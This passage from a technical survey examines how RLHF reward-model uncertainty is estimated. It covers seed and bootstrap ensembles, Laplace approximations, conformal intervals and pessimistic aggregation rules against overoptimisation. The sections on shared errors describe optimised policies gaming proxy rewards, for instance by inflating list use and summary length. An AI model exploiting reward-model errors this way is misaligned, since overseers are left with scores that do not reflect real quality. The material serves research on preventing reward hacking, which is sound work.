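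The theory considers coverage as well as accuracy, but KL is an imperfect measure of coverage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. The two methods' gold scores were more alike when they compared policies with the same proxy score. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, such as preferring one harmless phrase to another, which raises the KL without raising the proxy or gold score.

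KL does, however, set a lower limit on the coverage measure C̄, which is the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) under the new policy. By Jensen's inequality,

C̄ ≥ exp(KL)

At 10 nats, C̄ is at least 22,000. At 200 nats, where the first-round policies in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues collapsed, it is at least 10⁸⁶. The guarantee that the reward error grows by a factor of no more than √C̄ is useless well before that point. Since the policies collapsed so late, the reward models must have generalized far beyond the answers in their data.

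A measure based on features, such as the coverage term for pessimistic MLE, could describe this generalisation better, because it treats a new answer as covered if it differs from other answers in the same ways that the labelled pairs differ. Testing it would require the features of the labelled pairs and of the optimised policy's answers. The curves plot reward only against KL, so they can't show whether such a measure would predict the decline.

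## Experiments that estimate reward-model uncertainty

Pessimistic methods require a measure of how uncertain each estimated reward is. In the proofs, this measure is calculated from label counts or a feature matrix. A large reward model normally outputs only a score, so researchers have to estimate the score's uncertainty separately. For pessimism to help, the estimated uncertainty must be large where the score is badly wrong, especially on the answers that an optimised policy produces. It must also reflect uncertainty about the average reward, not disagreement among labellers.

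### Ways to estimate the uncertainty

The most common way to estimate reward uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models, and measure how much their scores for the same answer differ. Larger differences indicate more uncertainty. In the simplest version, all the models learn from the same labels but use different random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

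A seed ensemble can miss the uncertainty that comes from having few labels. If the reward is linear in fixed features and every member fits it by maximum likelihood with the same small penalty on large weights, there is only one solution. All members therefore make the same predictions, even with ten labels. Neural networks trained from different seeds do differ, but their spread reflects the randomness of training more than chance variation in the labels.

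Each member of a bootstrap ensemble learns from a random sample of the dataset, drawn with replacement. Any given comparison is missing from about 37% of these samples. A single comparison could mislead the greedy policy in the earlier four-answer problem. With five members, there is a 90% chance that at least one is trained without that comparison.

The Laplace approximation needs only one reward model. It treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around the fitted ones, with little spread in directions where a change would make the labels much less likely. This requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is too large for a whole language model, so researchers apply the method to the last layer or to low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback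 via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a scoring head with about 512 weights, so its matrix has only about 262,000 entries, but it uses the uncertainty to choose new comparisons, not for pessimism. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the low-rank version reduced overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling. On the last layer, the method gives much the same ellipsoid as pessimistic MLE. It accounts for the limited number of labels but treats the features as fixed.

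Other methods estimate uncertainty in the labels themselves. Some reward models predict a mean and a variance for each answer, and *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as aleatoric. Conformal methods predict a range of ratings and adjust its width until it contains a chosen share of held-out ratings.

| Estimator | Source of the spread | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with different seeds | Randomness in training | Chance in the labels, shared errors |
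| Bootstrap ensemble | Training and the choice of labels | Shared errors |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | Limited number of labels | Errors in the features |
| Mean and variance model | Differences between labels | Doubt about the mean |
| Conformal interval | Held-out ratings | Doubt about the mean, new kinds of answer |

### Turning several scores into one reward

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, compares three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The example uses λ = 0.5.

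| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, −0.9 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.49 |

The mean favours B, and the two pessimistic rules favour A. The variance rule depends on the units of reward, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

Comparison labels cause another problem because they don't determine the level of the reward. Suppose one ensemble member scores two answers 1 and 0, while another scores them 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0 for both answers. Adding 10 to the first member's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, but the minimum now always comes from the second member, which prefers the second answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum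 of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

### A single formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over each answer's reward and ask which single number should replace that distribution in the KL-regularised objective. Their two derivations lead to opposite corrections. Let the distribution be normal with mean μ and variance σ², and let β = 1/η be the weight of the KL penalty.

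The Bayesian derivation assumes that an answer with reward r is "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and averages this probability over the possible rewards. For a normal distribution,

average of exp(r/β) = exp( μ/β + σ²/(2β²) )

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty therefore raises the reward.

In the robust derivation, an adversary replaces the distribution with a worse one, Q, and pays β times the KL divergence between Q and the original. The adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by σ²/β and keep the variance. The divergence is then σ²/(2β²), so the effective reward is

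(μ − σ²/β) + β · σ²/(2β²) = μ − σ²/(2β)

Here uncertainty lowers the reward. With β = 0.2, the two derivations rank the following answers differently.

| Answer | μ | σ | Bayesian derivation | Robust derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Uncertain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.625 | 0.375 |

The first derivation gets a bonus because it averages exponentials of the reward, not because it is Bayesian. The regularised objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the possible rewards just replaces the reward with its mean μ, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly finds that a policy-gradient update is unchanged when each answer's advantage (its reward relative to other answers to the prompt) is replaced with its average under a last-layer Laplace posterior. Making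 the learner cautious takes an additional choice, such as training against an adversary or penalising advantages whose sign is uncertain.

For an ensemble of K members with scores r₁ to r_K, the robust formula becomes

−β · log( (exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_K/β)) / K )

It approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. The variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) matches it exactly for a normal distribution and approximates it otherwise. Hahami and colleagues illustrate how the variance rule fails with an ensemble in which eight members score an answer highly and two score it low. If those scores are 1 and 0, the results are as follows.

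| β | Robust formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a reward far below any member's score.

The default λ = 1/(2β), which Hahami and colleagues present as principled and needing no tuning, follows from using the same β for the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's. They do this for simplicity and note that the two play different roles. The corrected value is also not a lower confidence bound with a fixed probability. In the example with β = 0.2, the true reward exceeds it with probability 60% for the well-known answer and 89% for the uncertain one.

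A small ensemble estimates the variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of the variance with K members is sqrt(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. If five independent members score an answer, their sample variance is less than a tenth of the true variance about once in 57 cases. A policy that searches thousands of answers can find some on which the members' scores are close by chance, so the winner's curse also affects the penalty.

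The size of the formula's correction also depends on what the distribution represents. Suppose 10,000 people rate an answer, and half give it 0 and half give it 1. The ratings have a variance of 0.25, which lowers the effective reward by 0.625 when β = 0.2. The variance of their average is only 0.000025, which lowers it by less than 0.0001. The first correction penalises disagreement among raters, while the second penalises uncertainty about the mean rating. Hahami and colleagues want the second, but they don't test whether any reward model provides it, because their paper contains no experiments.

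### Five members with different seeds

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023, treating a gold reward model as the truth. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained from the same pretrained model on the same labels with different seeds. The data contained comparisons for 46,000 prompts. They ran the main tests with both clean labels and a set in which 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement. Several further tests used only the partly flipped set.

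With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 answers and proxies of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy (flipped) labels. The minimum and variance rules did not overoptimise, but the mean did when labels were noisy. All three rules produced gains of this size, so a large part of the benefit came from averaging out errors rather than from pessimism.

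With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest and barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and its final score was noticeably lower. Four or five ensemble members worked better than three, and most reasonable values of λ gave similar results.

The researchers also tracked the members' disagreement during PPO, measured by the variance of their scores. With clean labels, the variance almost tripled when the policy optimised the mean score. This is some evidence that disagreement grows as a policy moves into regions where the reward is unreliable. With flipped labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule but only 20% under the variance rule. The smaller increase is expected because the variance rule directly penalises disagreement. The experiment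 doesn't show whether the answers with the most disagreement also had the largest errors.

The members of an ensemble can share most of their weights to save memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three complete 1.3-billion-parameter reward models with one model that had three linear scoring heads. Policies trained with PPO against either ensemble received similar scores from a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. But the three heads use the same features, so differences between their scores can't reveal an error that is undetectable from those features.

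### Why pretraining matters

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning. They used T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each size, they pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, making 25 reward models per task. Members of a "pretrain ensemble" came from different pretraining runs, while members of a "finetune ensemble" shared a single pretraining run.

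The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For the summarisation and dialogue tasks, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points at every size. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Optimising a policy with reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially those from different pretraining runs.

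The ensembles had five members. For Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and best-of-N sampling, a larger T5 reward model judged the results.

| Reward | Win rate over the initial policy |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

The T5 judge was trained on the same human preference data as the ensembles, so its errors could resemble theirs. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, as a judge. For both summaries and dialogue, PaLM 2 rated responses obtained with either kind of ensemble above those obtained with single models. The advantage of pretrain ensembles over finetune ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for dialogue. With reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles also gave better trade-offs between reward and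 KL, although there was more overoptimisation under PaLM 2's ratings than under the T5 judge's.

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. More cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on summaries, but taking the minimum was worse overall than the alternatives. Fine-tuning five copies of one model therefore gives only part of the possible benefit, and pretraining several models takes far more compute.

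### Errors that every member shares

The pretrain ensembles still failed in ways that no member detected. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers did, whether it had optimised the whole ensemble or any one of three of its five members. Optimising for summary quality doubled the length of both the summaries and the longest passage they copied. Optimising for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers.

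Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but understate it far from the data. All members may extrapolate a weak pattern in the same direction. For example, if longer summaries are slightly better in the labelled data, five models may give a very long summary similarly high rewards, and subtracting the variance of those rewards will hardly lower its score.

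*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can detect such an error. If every member overvalues lists by 1, the scores are exactly the same as if lists really were better by 1 and the members were right. The two cases differ only in the true reward, so telling them apart requires either an assumption about the errors or outside evidence, such as a human judgement or an exact check.

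Their formula for correlated errors shows how little a larger ensemble can add. If J members have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. In a test with several reward models and two small generators, four members were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. Afrin and Shihab measured errors relative to another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that all members share, so the true figure could be higher.

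Correlated errors also weaken the minimum rule. The minimum overestimates the reward only if every member does. For five members whose errors are normally distributed with mean zero, this happens for 1 answer in 32 if the errors are independent, and for 1 in 6 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

In a further test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty gave 10.8%, one more problem. The five-model mean beat single models by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The generator was weak, and only 41% of the prompts in the wider set had any correct answer, so the test could easily miss a real difference between the rules. Even so, this test and the T5 results together support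 combining several reward models more strongly than they support combining them pessimistically.

### Whether disagreement follows the error

A direct test would compare an ensemble's disagreement with its error on an optimised policy's answers, but few experiments do this. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measures the variance among ten reward models built on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but it uses the preferred answers in benchmark datasets rather than answers from a policy optimised against the models. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak relation between ensemble uncertainty and error, and that choosing new comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Eisenstein and colleagues mention the ensemble members' shared pretraining as a possible reason.

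Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement during training in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They used DPO with three penalty strengths to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, then optimised each version against the mean score of a bootstrap ensemble. The ensemble had three 1.7-billion-parameter members trained on chat comparisons. Accuracy on mathematics problems served as the true reward.

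| DPO penalty β | Average disagreement | Reported damage from overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Disagreement and damage both increased with the penalty. Answers from the strongly penalised policies were also closer to the reward models' training data, measured by the angle between feature vectors. If these results hold up, an answer can be close to the data on average and still have an uncertain reward.

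The evidence is weak, however. Sahoo and colleagues describe the relation between penalty and damage as statistically significant, but three values fall in a given order by chance one time in six. Their damage measure counts only the periods when the learned reward exceeded the true reward, each measured relative to its starting value. This difference was negative for most of the training, and they interpret that as the learned reward being too high, which contradicts their own definition. They describe the correlation between disagreement and this difference only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Since the policies optimised the mean score, the experiment doesn't show what a pessimistic rule would have done.

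One alternative is to penalise distance from the data even when the reward models agree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that grows as an answer's features move away from those of the initial policy's answers. This could penalise the unusually long summaries that an ensemble accepts. But the penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not how much information the labels provide about its reward. If the initial policy's answers vary a lot in length, a long answer gets a small penalty even if no labelled pair compares answers of different lengths.

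### Conformal intervals

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a model to predict quantiles of an answer's rating and use the median as the reward. The prediction interval for an answer is the narrowest block of *k* adjacent gaps between its predicted quantiles. To set *k*, they find the smallest value that covers each rating in a held-out calibration set, then choose the smallest value that is enough for about 90% of those ratings.

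If the new answer and its rating come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the interval contains the rating with probability at least 90%, even if the model's quantiles are inaccurate. The guarantee covers individual ratings, not their mean. An answer that half of all people rate 1 and half rate 5 needs an interval from 1 to 5, however many people have rated it. Pan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the interval has approximately the right coverage for almost every answer, provided the quantiles become accurate.

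The guarantee weakens when a policy's answer probabilities differ from those in the calibration data. Suppose the intervals miss 10% of ratings, and these are all the ratings of one unusual kind of answer. If a policy gives only that kind of answer, its intervals will always be wrong. In general, the share of misses is at most 10% times the largest ratio of the new policy's answer probabilities to those in the calibration data. Once that ratio reaches 10, the bound is 100%, so every interval could miss. The method therefore needs the same kind of coverage as the earlier proofs.

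For each method, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how well the method predicted the ratings of those answers. Their own method explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Because each method was tested on a different half, these figures reflect both accurate prediction and the selection of easy answers. A method can do well by leaving out answers on which labellers disagree. The experiments don't include any policy training, although the abstract claims less reward hacking and better alignment.

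Pan and colleagues also propose using the intervals in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Their rule shrinks the resulting advantage towards zero when the answer's score is uncertain. This differs from pessimism because it reduces the penalty for an uncertain low score as well as the credit for an uncertain high one. In their example, a verbose answer gets a mistaken score of 20 and raises the group average to 9, so a good answer with a score of 8 falls below the average. The rule reduces the credit for the verbose answer but leaves the average at 9, so the good answer still gets a negative advantage. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift in the policy's answers could make the intervals unreliable, and they leave broader tests of policy training to later work.
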